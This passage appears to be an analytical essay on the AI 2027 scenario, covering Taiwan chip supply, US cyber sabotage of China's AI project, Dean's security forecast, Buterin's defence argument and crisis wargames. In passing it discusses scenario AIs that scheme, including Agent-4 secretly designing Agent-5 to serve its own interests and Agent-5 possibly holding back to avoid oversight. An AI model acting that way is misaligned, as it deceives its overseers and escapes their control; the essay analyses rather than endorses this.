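Packaging is a bigger problem. An AI chip needs advanced packaging to connect its processor to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data. Dean names packaging and memory as the main limits on AI chip production through 2027. He thinks TSMC has enough capacity for the earlier step of printing circuits on silicon wafers, since AI chips used at most 3% of its two most advanced production lines in 2023. During a blockade, the Arizona factories could switch from phone processors to AI chips, but they would still need somewhere to package them.

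In April 2026, much of TSMC's Arizona output still went back to Taiwan for packaging, though the company had started building a packaging plant in Arizona and aimed to have the capacity there before 2029, according to 정 in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*. The American packaging company Amkor planned to open its own Arizona plant in early 2028. In June 2026, the two companies announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor there. None of this would help in August 2027, because a blockade of Taiwan would still cut off Arizona chips that have to be packaged on the island.

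Intel and Samsung also make advanced chips outside Taiwan, but Dean puts TSMC's share of its market at about 90%. Other manufacturers could not quickly take over TSMC's orders, because a customer has to redesign a chip before another company can make it. Samsung is also one of three large suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, along with Micron and the market leader, SK Hynix. None of the three is Taiwanese, so a blockade might leave much of the world's memory production intact and still stop AI chips at the packaging stage.

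Estimates of how long the gap would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A much more pessimistic estimate is that the world's output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Even the shorter estimate is twice the ten months between the theft of Agent-2 and the arrival of superintelligence in AI 2027's race ending.

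American companies should be less exposed to the loss of Taiwan's chips by the end of the decade. If Arizona and other sites replaced enough production to cut the loss from 80% of new chips to 60%, the American lead in computing power after a year would be 4.7 to 1 instead of 3.9 to 1.

### What China would lose

China's losses are harder to estimate, and they could cancel most of the benefit. *Taiwan war timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage because China also depends on Taiwan for compute. In a conflict, the United States would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and act against smuggling. Chinese chip factories would keep running unless they were bombed, but their chips are not yet competitive. The outcome would depend on whether American or Chinese production grew faster, which the post says is uncertain.

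Evidence about Chinese output is thin. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site, mentions plans for more than 600,000 AI chips in 2025, but also says that only 20–50% of the chips made with China's 7-nanometer process worked and that high-bandwidth memory was scarce. The plan doesn't show how many chips the factories delivered, but it gives a rough upper limit. Dean expected the world to make 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so China needed about 1.3 million to keep a 12% share. Even if China had met its plan and every chip had matched an H100, domestic factories would have supplied less than half of that.

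This makes it reasonable to assume that China would lose at least half of its new chips, as in the example where the American lead falls only to 5.4 to 1. China may do better by August 2027 as its own industry grows, but in a blockade it could also lose some of the compute it already uses. Dean estimated that in late 2024 Chinese companies owned about 9% of the world's AI compute and used about 14%. The difference came from chips in other countries, many in Malaysia and Singapore, which Chinese companies rented or smuggled home. Washington could press the owners of the rented chips to cut off their Chinese customers on the first day of a crisis.

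In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting computing power in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know their chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide, a tiny fraction of what frontier AI needs. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data center if the data center starts using them for such customers. Exporters also need licenses to send certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

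Direct sales have almost stopped too. In 2025 President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation, but his administration refused to allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, about 2% of its data center revenue of $107.6 billion. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data center computing in China.

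In AI 2027, Washington tightens its chip controls in August 2027, about nine months later than the real US government did. If the new rule works, China will lose much of its foreign computing power in peacetime, and a blockade would take away less. The ratio after a yearlong blockade would then be closer to 3.9 to 1 than to 5.4 to 1. Smuggling makes this estimate less certain, because nobody outside the trade knows how many Taiwanese chips still reach China illegally.

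## The American cyberattacks on China's hardened data centers

A blockade of Taiwan would deny each side new chips, and sabotage could also slow the chips already running. But the cyberattacks that the American President orders after the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 do no serious immediate damage. This is surprising because the United States has the better hacking AI and can run thousands of copies of it.

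*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how far each side could slow the other's AI research. Its estimates make the early failure of the American attacks believable, but they also imply that the United States would have a much stronger option by the end of 2027.

### Why the attacks of February 2027 do little

China starts hardening its AI project in mid-2026, well before the theft. By February 2027 the CDZ holds 40% of the country's AI compute, or about 2 million H100-equivalents according to AI 2027's *Footnotes*. Because the site is air-gapped, anything harmful has to arrive with a person, a delivery or a piece of equipment. The site's internal divisions limit how far damage can spread, and the separation of staff limits what any one employee can reveal or change.

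Dean thinks that by mid-2027 only extreme separation and air-gapping keep American cyberattacks from overwhelming the Chinese project.

The same measures also deprive the United States of its spies. Dean expects 400 DeepCent employees to have access to the company's most sensitive research in December 2026, with three of them leaking to the Americans. By April 2027 he expects 300 to have access and only one to be leaking, and China removes that last spy in May. Dean describes these people passing on information but not sabotaging anything, though an insider is the most obvious way across an air gap. The United States therefore loses its human access just before its AI hackers become formidable.

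Still, the CDZ is not impregnable in February. Dean rates security on a scale of one to five, adapted from the American research organization RAND. A project at level 4 can reliably withstand an ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers, involving about 100 people and $10 million. A project at level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation, involving about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years of preparation. DeepCent's protection for its model weights rises from 3.4 in December 2026 to 4.2 in April 2027, so a top-priority American operation in February might well have succeeded. However, the ratings measure protection against theft, which requires getting terabytes of data out of the site. Sabotage is a different problem because the attacker has to get something in and know what it will do there.

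How surprising the failure is depends on how long the Americans had been preparing. Dean expects only minor attempts at sabotage in 2026. If American agencies began serious work on the CDZ after the theft, a weak first attempt is unsurprising. If they had been working on it since construction started, the failure is harder to explain, especially as China was still moving researchers into the zone in early 2027.

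The President's decision to retaliate may also have made the attacks less effective. Dean expects both sides to hide their early attacks, because an undiscovered fault can trouble a rival for weeks or months. But the February attacks are retaliation, which works as a warning only if China notices it, and noticing it would have given Chinese engineers a reason to search for faults. AI 2027 says only that the attacks fail to do serious *immediate* damage, which leaves room for some hidden effect later.

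### The compute outside the zone

Most of the 60% of China's AI compute outside the CDZ would have been a poor alternative target. AI 2027 explains that much of the compute outside the national project runs things like recommendation algorithms for social networks, and that much of it is scattered among small clusters. Disabling those machines would have hurt Chinese companies and their customers without slowing DeepCent. It would also have turned a dispute about one AI project into an attack on the civilian economy.

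DeepCent does use some of the compute outside the CDZ, though. The clearest figures are for August 2027, when 60% of China's compute is in the CDZ and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less important work. If American hackers had disabled all of that 15%, DeepCent would have lost a fifth of its computing power.

The opportunity for cyberattacks was probably larger in February. Almost half of China's AI compute was already working for the DeepCent-led group in mid-2026, when the CDZ was new. If the group's share was between 50% and 75% in February, between a fifth and almost half of its compute was still outside the CDZ. DeepCent was hurrying to get Agent-2 running at the time, and losing that compute might have delayed it by weeks. No cyberattack could take back the stolen weights, because China could copy them as often as it liked.

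By August, China has removed most of this vulnerability. According to AI 2027, it keeps data centers without hardened security out of the central project for fear of American cyberattacks. About a quarter of its compute therefore contributes nothing to DeepCent. Some of those chips would be used for ordinary business anyway, but the fear of attack may be harming China more than the attacks themselves.

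### How the forecast estimates sabotage

Dean compares the two sides' AIs by their hacking horizon, the length of hacking task that an AI completes 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a top five-person team would take. The advantage in the table is OpenBrain's horizon divided by DeepCent's. Dean measures the effect of sabotage by the fraction it cuts from a rival's AI R&D progress multiplier.

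| Date | OpenBrain's horizon | DeepCent's horizon | OpenBrain's advantage | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5x | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4x | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4x | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50x | 40% | 5% |

To judge how large an advantage has to be before it matters, Dean used a poll of about ten participants in an AI security workshop in January 2025. Participants assumed that the two countries were sabotaging each other's AI projects and that China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day. They then estimated how long the American horizon would have to be for sabotage to add at least a month to the US lead within three months. The group's answer was 23.2 days, an advantage of about 23x. Gaining one month in three means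 slowing the rival by roughly a third.

By this standard, the February attacks had little chance of success. OpenBrain's advantage in April is 2.4x, about a tenth of what the participants thought necessary. DeepCent's horizon at that point is ten hours, roughly a working day, which is close to the situation the participants had in mind.

The advantage then grows suddenly. If it rises at a steady rate between August and December, it passes 23x in early November. DeepCent's hacking horizon is about two months behind OpenBrain's in August and still only about two and a half months behind in December. But OpenBrain's horizon roughly doubles every month between April and August and grows almost fivefold every month after that, so even a short delay leaves DeepCent with a much shorter horizon.

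This all depends on a small poll and a long extrapolation. The participants were considering an AI that could do tasks that would take an expert team a day. By December 2027, even DeepCent's AI can do tasks that would take such a team two years, and nobody knows whether a 23x advantage would mean the same thing at that level. Dean interprets the answer as a range of 10x to 50x, which would put the change anywhere from late September to December.

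The horizons grow more speculative as the scenario goes on. Dean bases the early ones on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, and he expects OpenBrain's AI to solve all of them by December 2026. After that, he assumes hacking ability rises with the progress multiplier. The 50x advantage therefore depends on the scenario's intelligence explosion, and if AI research speeds up less, the United States gets that advantage later or never.

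Some of Dean's numbers are also wrong. He converts each horizon into the number of top hackers an AI could replace for a day by multiplying by five, the size of the team, and dividing by eight hours. He correctly gives 250 hackers for OpenBrain's 400 hours in August. DeepCent's ten hours in April should give about six, but he reports 15, the same number as for OpenBrain.

A more important error is in a footnote, where Dean writes that Chinese sabotage reduces the American multiplier from 27.78 to 25 in August 2027. That is a 10% cut, but his table gives 3%, which would put the multiplier without sabotage at about 25.8. The 10% figure is for American sabotage of DeepCent in the same month, so he probably used the wrong row.

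The difference between the table and the footnote has little effect on the August race. If the table is right, OpenBrain's research would be about 2.3 times as fast as DeepCent's without any sabotage and 2.5 times as fast with it. If the footnote were right, the two sides' attacks would cancel out and the ratio would be 2.5 either way. The more important difference is that China would then be as good at sabotage as the United States and could retaliate in kind. The table is more consistent with the rest of the forecast, in which China's AIs are significantly worse at hacking.

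### The American option in late 2027

By December 2027, American sabotage seriously slows DeepCent's research, which runs at 200 times normal speed instead of about 333. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by only 5%, so sabotage by both sides raises the American advantage in research speed from about 3.2x to 5x. If DeepCent's slowdown averages 25% between August and December, it loses about a month of progress, compared with about five days for OpenBrain.

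Delaying China by a month would matter because OpenBrain's lead is only two or three months. In October 2027, those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that sabotaging China would probably require kinetic strikes. Their skepticism about hacking is reasonable in mid-October, when OpenBrain's modeled advantage is about 14x, below the workshop's threshold, but it would be much less reasonable a few weeks later. If cyberattacks slowed DeepCent by 40%, it would need 3.3 months instead of two to close a two-month gap. OpenBrain could then pause for almost six weeks longer without losing its lead or resorting to kinetic strikes.

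Agent-4, the best hacker available, is also the system under suspicion. It already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and shutting it down would remove much of the advantage that makes sabotage work. By December that advantage comes from Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4's interests. To use Agent-5, the government would have to let an untrustworthy AI carry out secret attacks on a nuclear power.

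In the race ending, OpenBrain comes close to doing this in November, when it gives Agent-5 more autonomy after the promise of untraceable cyberattacks on China. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no such attacks afterward, although Dean's forecast for the same ending has sabotage slowing DeepCent by 40% in December. Agent-5 may be holding back because the Americans trust it largely out of fear of China, and a badly damaged rival would give them time to check on it. AI 2027 doesn't suggest this motive, however, and without it the absence of attacks seems to be an oversight.

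The slowdown ending makes more use of sabotage, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with Dean's model. Sabotage has already slowed DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027, when the two sides' AIs are about equally capable and, by the workshop's standard, should achieve far less. Kokotajlo and colleagues pair the 40% slowdown of February 2028 with multipliers of 200 for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent, while Dean's forecast for the race ending pairs the same slowdown with multipliers of 1,000 and 200.

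Part of the explanation is that the slowdown ending also counts the delay caused by China's precautions. AI 2027 explains that concentrating everything in the CDZ makes DeepCent more secure but creates a single point of failure, so its engineers add internal checks and work more cautiously. OpenBrain has five times the compute, so it can deploy more hackers and take more precautions. If these delays account for most of the 25%, the threat of sabotage causes much of the slowdown, which is one reason some strategists want to make such threats a permanent form of deterrence.

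### Whether AI helps the defender more

These estimates assume that a better hacking AI gives the attacker an advantage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives its leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same.

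Buterin argues that an attacker with a superhuman bug-finding AI will find many bugs if developers lack one, but will find little left to exploit if developers can run their own on every program before releasing it. He adds that programmers already make fewer errors per line when they use the best security methods, and that they are getting better at isolating the parts of a system that have to be trusted. He expects some bugs to survive, either because people can't state exactly what they want a program to do or because the software isn't important enough to secure, but neither exception should apply to software that lives depend on.

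The evidence for the trend is thin, since it comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. Buterin also admits that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. His argument is about a rogue AI attacking humanity, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to American sabotage of DeepCent.

Buterin's argument applies best to early 2027, when DeepCent has just stolen Agent-2 and can use it to search its own systems for the flaws that American copies of Agent-2 would look for. The theft that provokes the American attacks therefore also helps China withstand them. The argument is weaker in late 2027, because Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead. With a 50x gap in hacking horizon, OpenBrain's AI could find flaws that DeepCent's cannot. His reasoning therefore fits both the failure of the attacks in February and the large slowdown in December.

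In a reply on the forum LessWrong, cited here as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) wrote that offense generally beats defense where AI is concerned. He feared that defenders six months behind would lose, partly because a more capable AI could sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. By that measure, DeepCent should have some chance of defending itself, since it is within three months for almost all of 2027, though three months is a very long time when hacking ability grows almost fivefold every month.

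Kokotajlo also pointed out that a country with perfectly secure computers could still lose a war to an army of robots. This is a good answer to Buterin about an AI takeover, but it matters less for sabotage in 2027, when neither side has a robot army and DeepCent only needs to keep its computers working. If better cyberdefense made hacking fail, a determined President might order a missile strike instead.

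On hacking alone, AI 2027 largely agrees with Buterin, predicting that better AI will eventually favor cyberdefense. Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach a point in 2028 where defense has the advantage. The American window for an attack would then open around November 2027 and start to close during 2028. An American leader who understood this would feel some pressure to attack quickly.

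### What real tests and Stuxnet suggest

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander predicted that people would become frightened of AI hacking before AI-enabled bioterrorism, partly because AI was improving so quickly at coding. Tests in 2026 support the part about hacking. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

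This is roughly in line with Dean's forecast, or a little ahead of it. He expected OpenBrain's best AI to have a five-hour hacking horizon in December 2026, meaning it would succeed half the time at tasks that take 25 hours of expert labor. Mythos Preview succeeded less than a third of the time at a slightly shorter task, but eight months earlier. One simulated network is too little to establish a horizon, but the result makes it harder to argue that the story's hackers are implausibly good for early 2027.

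The test is much less informative about the CDZ, because the institute gave the model access to an undefended network at the start. An attack on the CDZ would have to cross an air gap and then deal with guards, internal barriers and defensive AIs. A model that can take over an undefended network might be very useful, but only after a saboteur has found a way in.

The best-known attack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Natanz had no internet connection, but people and equipment still had to go in and out, and they carried the software inside. By common estimates it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also spread to computers outside Iran, and security researchers discovered it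 in 2010.

Stuxnet shows that the CDZ's air gap would not have made sabotage impossible. The CDZ may be more exposed than Natanz in one respect, because it grows from 2 million to 5 million H100-equivalents between February and August 2027. Chips equal to about 500,000 H100s therefore arrive every month, all of which China has to trust or inspect. AI 2027 lists chip deliveries among the most promising routes for an attack.

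The damage at Natanz was modest, though. The plant lost about a ninth of its centrifuges, which is closer to Dean's 10% slowdown in August than to his 40% in December, and Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. The attackers also needed several years and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. American planners who started on the CDZ in February 2027 would have had ten months before superintelligence arrived, and the site's hardware and software were constantly changing. They could succeed only if AI sped up the preparation for sabotage about as much as it sped up AI research.

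## How China might answer a cyberattack, and what crisis exercises show

In AI 2027, the American attacks of February 2027 lead only to troop movements around Taiwan and more hacking. China could also have disrupted American power, water or transport, attacked Taiwan's networks, stopped exports of critical minerals, or used limited force.

Beijing had reasons to hold back in February. It had just stolen Agent-2, a frontier AI model, and DeepCent needed time to get it running. The attacks had done little harm, and a larger fight would have put the gain from the theft at risk. The sabotage in the slowdown ending is a much greater provocation because it does DeepCent real harm.

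### Chinese access to American infrastructure

China could answer a cyberattack using access it reportedly already has to American infrastructure. In 2023 and 2024, US agencies disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into these systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI in warning that the hackers might be positioning themselves for disruptive attacks (*PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*). CISA (2025) later reported that most of the victims were in communications, energy, transport and water. American officials think China wants to be able to slow a US military mobilization, and investigators found some of the intrusions in Guam, where the US has important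 bases. China denies any involvement.

Experts disagree about how much of this access remains. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports that NSA and FBI officials think they have dealt successfully with some of the Chinese campaigns. But Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in early 2026 that Volt Typhoon was "still very active". According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos found that during 2025 the hackers had moved beyond office networks to devices connected to the systems that run physical equipment, and had stolen sensor and operating data. A second group breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Lee believes investigators will never find some of the compromised sites.

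Both sides have a reason to favor their own answer, since the NSA wants credit for its work and Dragos sells protection against such hackers. But CISA's more recent statements are closer to Lee's view. In April 2026, CISA and several foreign partners warned that Volt Typhoon and similar groups were hiding behind networks of hijacked home and office devices (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). In May, CISA launched CI Fortify, a program to help utilities keep operating while under attack. On the program's web page, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), CISA states that Chinese hackers have placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure.

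China could therefore probably cause some disruption, but it might struggle to slow OpenBrain. The obvious way to do that from outside is to cut power to its data centers, but they have backup generators. Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon, while many water utilities never will. Attacking a small town's water would be easier, but it would frighten civilians without delaying AI research.

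Such an attack would also use up access that China may have been saving for a war over Taiwan, because once hackers switch off a pump or a port crane, defenders know where to look. But China could lose that access by waiting, since better American AI should be better at finding intruders. In AI 2027, a Chinese planner in the spring of 2027 would have to assume that many of these footholds will be gone by winter.

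How far the United States escalated would probably depend on how many people died. In three cyber wargames reported by CSIS (2025), the American participants agreed that recovery at home had to come first, though in the China scenario they were eager to leave that work to domestic agencies. They disagreed about whether to retaliate sharply abroad. The researchers expect future games to show that players choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and that fear of rapid escalation restrains them more against a near-equal power than against a country such as Iran. If that is right, Beijing could reduce the risk of a strong military response by disrupting freight instead of hospitals or drinking water, though it could not be sure that nobody would die.

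This is a more serious threat than AI 2027's numbers suggest. Dean's security forecast predicts that Chinese sabotage would barely slow OpenBrain, but the forecast measures the effect on AI research, and China's best targets may be elsewhere. According to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, China outpaces the United States in some areas of offensive hacking. In *The Cyber Gap* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that Washington lacks both the defenses and the credible deterrent to counter the threat.

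### Taiwan's networks, minerals and limited force

Taiwan is a closer target, and China could attack its networks without touching American territory. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the organizers of one exercise want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting a war. In a drill on August 13, 2026, Taiwan cut mobile internet speeds in the north of the island to 1% of normal for half an hour, though calls and text messages still worked (*Taiwan throttles mobile internet speeds in defence drill*, The Straits Times). The drill left out the south and east, which are important to the military and industry. *Taiwan Transforms Civilian Preparedness Into Regional Resilience Model* (Chan) describes other measures under discussion, including satellite backups,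 protection for undersea cables and small local power grids.

China would lose little directly, apart from exposing network access it would want in a war. The main danger is that Taipei and Washington could mistake a warning for the start of an invasion, which defense analysts expect to open with cyberattacks and a communications blackout. The risk would be high in February 2027, when the United States and China are already moving forces around the island. A cyberattack on Taiwan would also not affect the chips already running in American data centers.

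Export bans on minerals are much less likely to lead to fighting. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals and almost all of its gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics. It used this leverage in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after Washington announced new chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

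A ban on mineral exports would cost China little in lost sales, since these markets are small. The greater harm to China would come later, because every ban gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries, which makes the next ban less effective. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or sanctions. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* points out that a complete break in trade could hold back AI in both countries, which would suit the side that is losing the race. Buyers have stockpiles and can find supplies through third countries, so a ban that began in February might not hurt American data centers before superintelligence arrives in December. The ban would be useful mainly for bargaining, since AI 2027's China wants a treaty and has little else to trade for one. It is therefore odd that the scenario never mentions minerals.

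Limited force would be far more dangerous. China could seize one of the small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, or shoot down an American drone. Either would make it hard for China to keep presenting the dispute as law enforcement, and would help Washington build a coalition. Such fighting can be hard to contain, as some players in the CSIS blockade games found.

A missile strike on data centers in the continental United States would be riskier still, because American officers could not tell whether incoming long-range missiles carried nuclear warheads. Covert sabotage would avoid that problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirs up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, acting as US policymakers, struggled to distinguish protest from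 foreign sabotage in time to respond. That delay would protect China at first, but if investigators later proved its involvement, the President would be dealing with a Chinese attack on American soil.

### What players did in three kinds of exercise

A tabletop exercise can show which of these options people choose when they have to decide quickly. On July 21, 2026, CSIS had members of two House committees defend the United States in a Taiwan crisis set in the summer of 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. In the scenario, China surrounds Taiwan with its largest military exercise yet, which amounts to a quarantine, while American intelligence detects preparations to hack the transport networks that US forces would need. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), players also had to decide whether moving US forces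 would deter China or make the crisis worse.

As CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports. The other five involved AI or data, such as stolen credentials, false sensor readings and the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent.

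In the first of three moves, the members of Congress spread their defenses widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports. It disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running. In the second move, it attacked the ports again, along with the companies that connect shippers, carriers and the military. In the last move, it targeted the data and software used to route cargo. China did little permanent damage in the game, but it gained time while the Americans sorted out their supply lines.

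The rules made some Chinese success very likely. If each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on each of ten targets, an attacker who moved second could put six on each of five targets and win half of them. Real defenders have a similar problem, so the rule has some basis in reality, but the result is weak evidence of how well American ports would hold up.

The game is also weak evidence of what China's leaders would choose. CSIS trained its agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and concluded that the game showed how well such an agent can mimic Beijing. But there was no real Chinese decision to compare the agent's choices with. The House Committee on Homeland Security adds that the training material was public, so it could include only operations that someone had discovered and disclosed.

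Other experiments with AI players are a reason for caution. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which the AI suggested useful responses that the human team had overlooked, but was sometimes unreliable. Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* covers a study in which AI models playing against each other used nuclear weapons in 95% of tests. An AI rival can surprise players and expose gaps in their defenses, but its willingness to take risks may be a poor guide to Xi Jinping's.

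In RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercise, people decided how far to escalate. It belongs to the "Day After AGI" series, about crises connected with artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. RAND ran it six times in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the President in emergencies. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarizes the results and the scenario, in which American spies learn that China has built LING MAO, an AI that finds and repairs flaws in software, and begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and Taiwan's networks fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the culprit could also be a third party or an AI that has escaped control.

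The players were willing to escalate despite this uncertainty. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described their position as "use it or lose it". They feared a permanent change in the balance of power more than retaliation, although they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how advanced comparable American systems were.

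In AI 2027, China is the country that fears falling permanently behind, and it could lose its access to American utilities in the same way. If Chinese officials reasoned like these American players, they would answer sabotage with sabotage. But because the players mostly chose hacking and espionage, their reaction is better evidence for a severe cyber conflict than for an invasion of Taiwan.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, runs the exercises closest to the scenario. AI 2027 does not report how many of them ended in war, and a commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* has asked the team to publish the rules. Without the count or the rules, outsiders can't tell whether the scenario's peaceful endings reflect what usually happened in the exercises or what the authors chose to write.

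In one exercise, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and considered both American dominance and the risk of human extinction unacceptable. The exercise began about nine months before superintelligence. China focused on safety and on catching up in compute, and sought a treaty. It failed to get one because it had nothing to offer a US government that was ahead and unafraid of AI, and even partners such as Brazil would not oppose the United States. According to one player, the AIs won easily. In an earlier exercise, an unusually cautious US government led an international pause and the humans won.

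Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, thought that China could have been bolder and pressed for a deal earlier. In the scenario, China also asks for a treaty late and accepts a refusal. The exercise gives some support to this passive portrayal, because playing China competently did not produce a better result when it had so little time and leverage. But Kokotajlo's reaction suggests that he doubts passivity was China's best choice.

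In that exercise, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's compute, which suddenly made Taiwan more important. At the growth rate in Dean's compute forecast, a month of new chips adds about 7% to the world's stock. If missiles destroyed half the stock, a month's production would add about 14% to what was left. Strikes on data centers could therefore start a fight over Taiwan, even if both governments meant to keep the two disputes separate.

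All these exercises share some weaknesses. They have few players, most of them American, and none will face real consequences if they choose badly. The organizers also decide what the players believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the Day After AGI series, a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion of a crisis that RAND has written. Anyone told that China has a breakthrough system and that American access is vanishing will feel pressure to act fast. Six runs of such a scenario can reveal arguments that officials might make, but they can't show how likely war is.

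More senior players have since taken part in such exercises. In May 2026, security officials from six federal agencies and leaders of several AI companies attended a RAND retreat that included a "cyber surprise" exercise, according to Sunnylands (2026), the retreat center that hosted it. Their participation improves the evidence about Washington, but not about Beijing. Neither Red Kraken nor Cyber Surprise starts with the event in AI 2027, an American attack on China's AI project. A newer RAND game, Breakwater, is closer because it examines when competitors in an AI race might use hacking or military force to slow each other down, according to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

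### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

History is more reassuring than the exercises. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyber conflict spreads to new targets and becomes more severe, but has not yet escalated beyond cyberspace. In one of the rare exceptions, Israel bombed a building in 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes.

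Iran's reaction to Stuxnet, the software that damaged its uranium plant, is the nearest precedent for how China might respond to a cyberattack in AI 2027. Iran's leaders considered their nuclear program vital, yet they did not respond with open force. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with flooding the websites of US banks with traffic between 2011 and 2013. US officials also blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

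This kind of restraint is easier because most cyberattacks kill nobody and engineers can usually repair the damage. The victim may need months to identify the attacker, by which time tempers have cooled, and both governments can stay quiet about what happened. States that are ready to fight also have weapons more dependable than cyberattacks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cites an article in which Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke ask why cyberattacks had played such a small part even in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

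AI may weaken some of these restraints. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have kept most publicly known cyber operations from having strategic effects, and he expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If hacking can do lasting damage to a country's most important project, past reactions to mostly smaller attacks are a poor guide to how its government will react.

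Iran could replace its centrifuges and carry on, but AI research is moving so fast in late 2027 that DeepCent might never make up a month lost on a project both sides consider decisive. China also has nuclear weapons and a far stronger military than Iran, so its leaders would have more options if they decided hacking was not enough.

Iran could answer Stuxnet with cyberattacks of its own, and doing so may have satisfied its leaders that they had not simply given in. China has a similar option in February 2027, when the American attacks have done little harm and Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities offers a way to retaliate without military force. AI 2027 is therefore believable when it avoids war that month, but much less so when it leaves out any Chinese retaliation. By the following winter, American sabotage is slowing DeepCent by 25–40%, Chinese hackers can barely slow OpenBrain,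 and better AI has probably found many of their old footholds in American utilities. A Chinese leader who still wanted to even the race would need something other than cyberattacks.

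## Why a country falling behind might strike first

In AI 2027, China can see by the autumn of 2027 that it is falling further behind the United States. Before the Americans caught its last spy, it learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In October it joins summits where European leaders, India, Israel and Russia demand a pause in AI development. In November it offers Washington concessions in return for a treaty, but it tries nothing more forceful.

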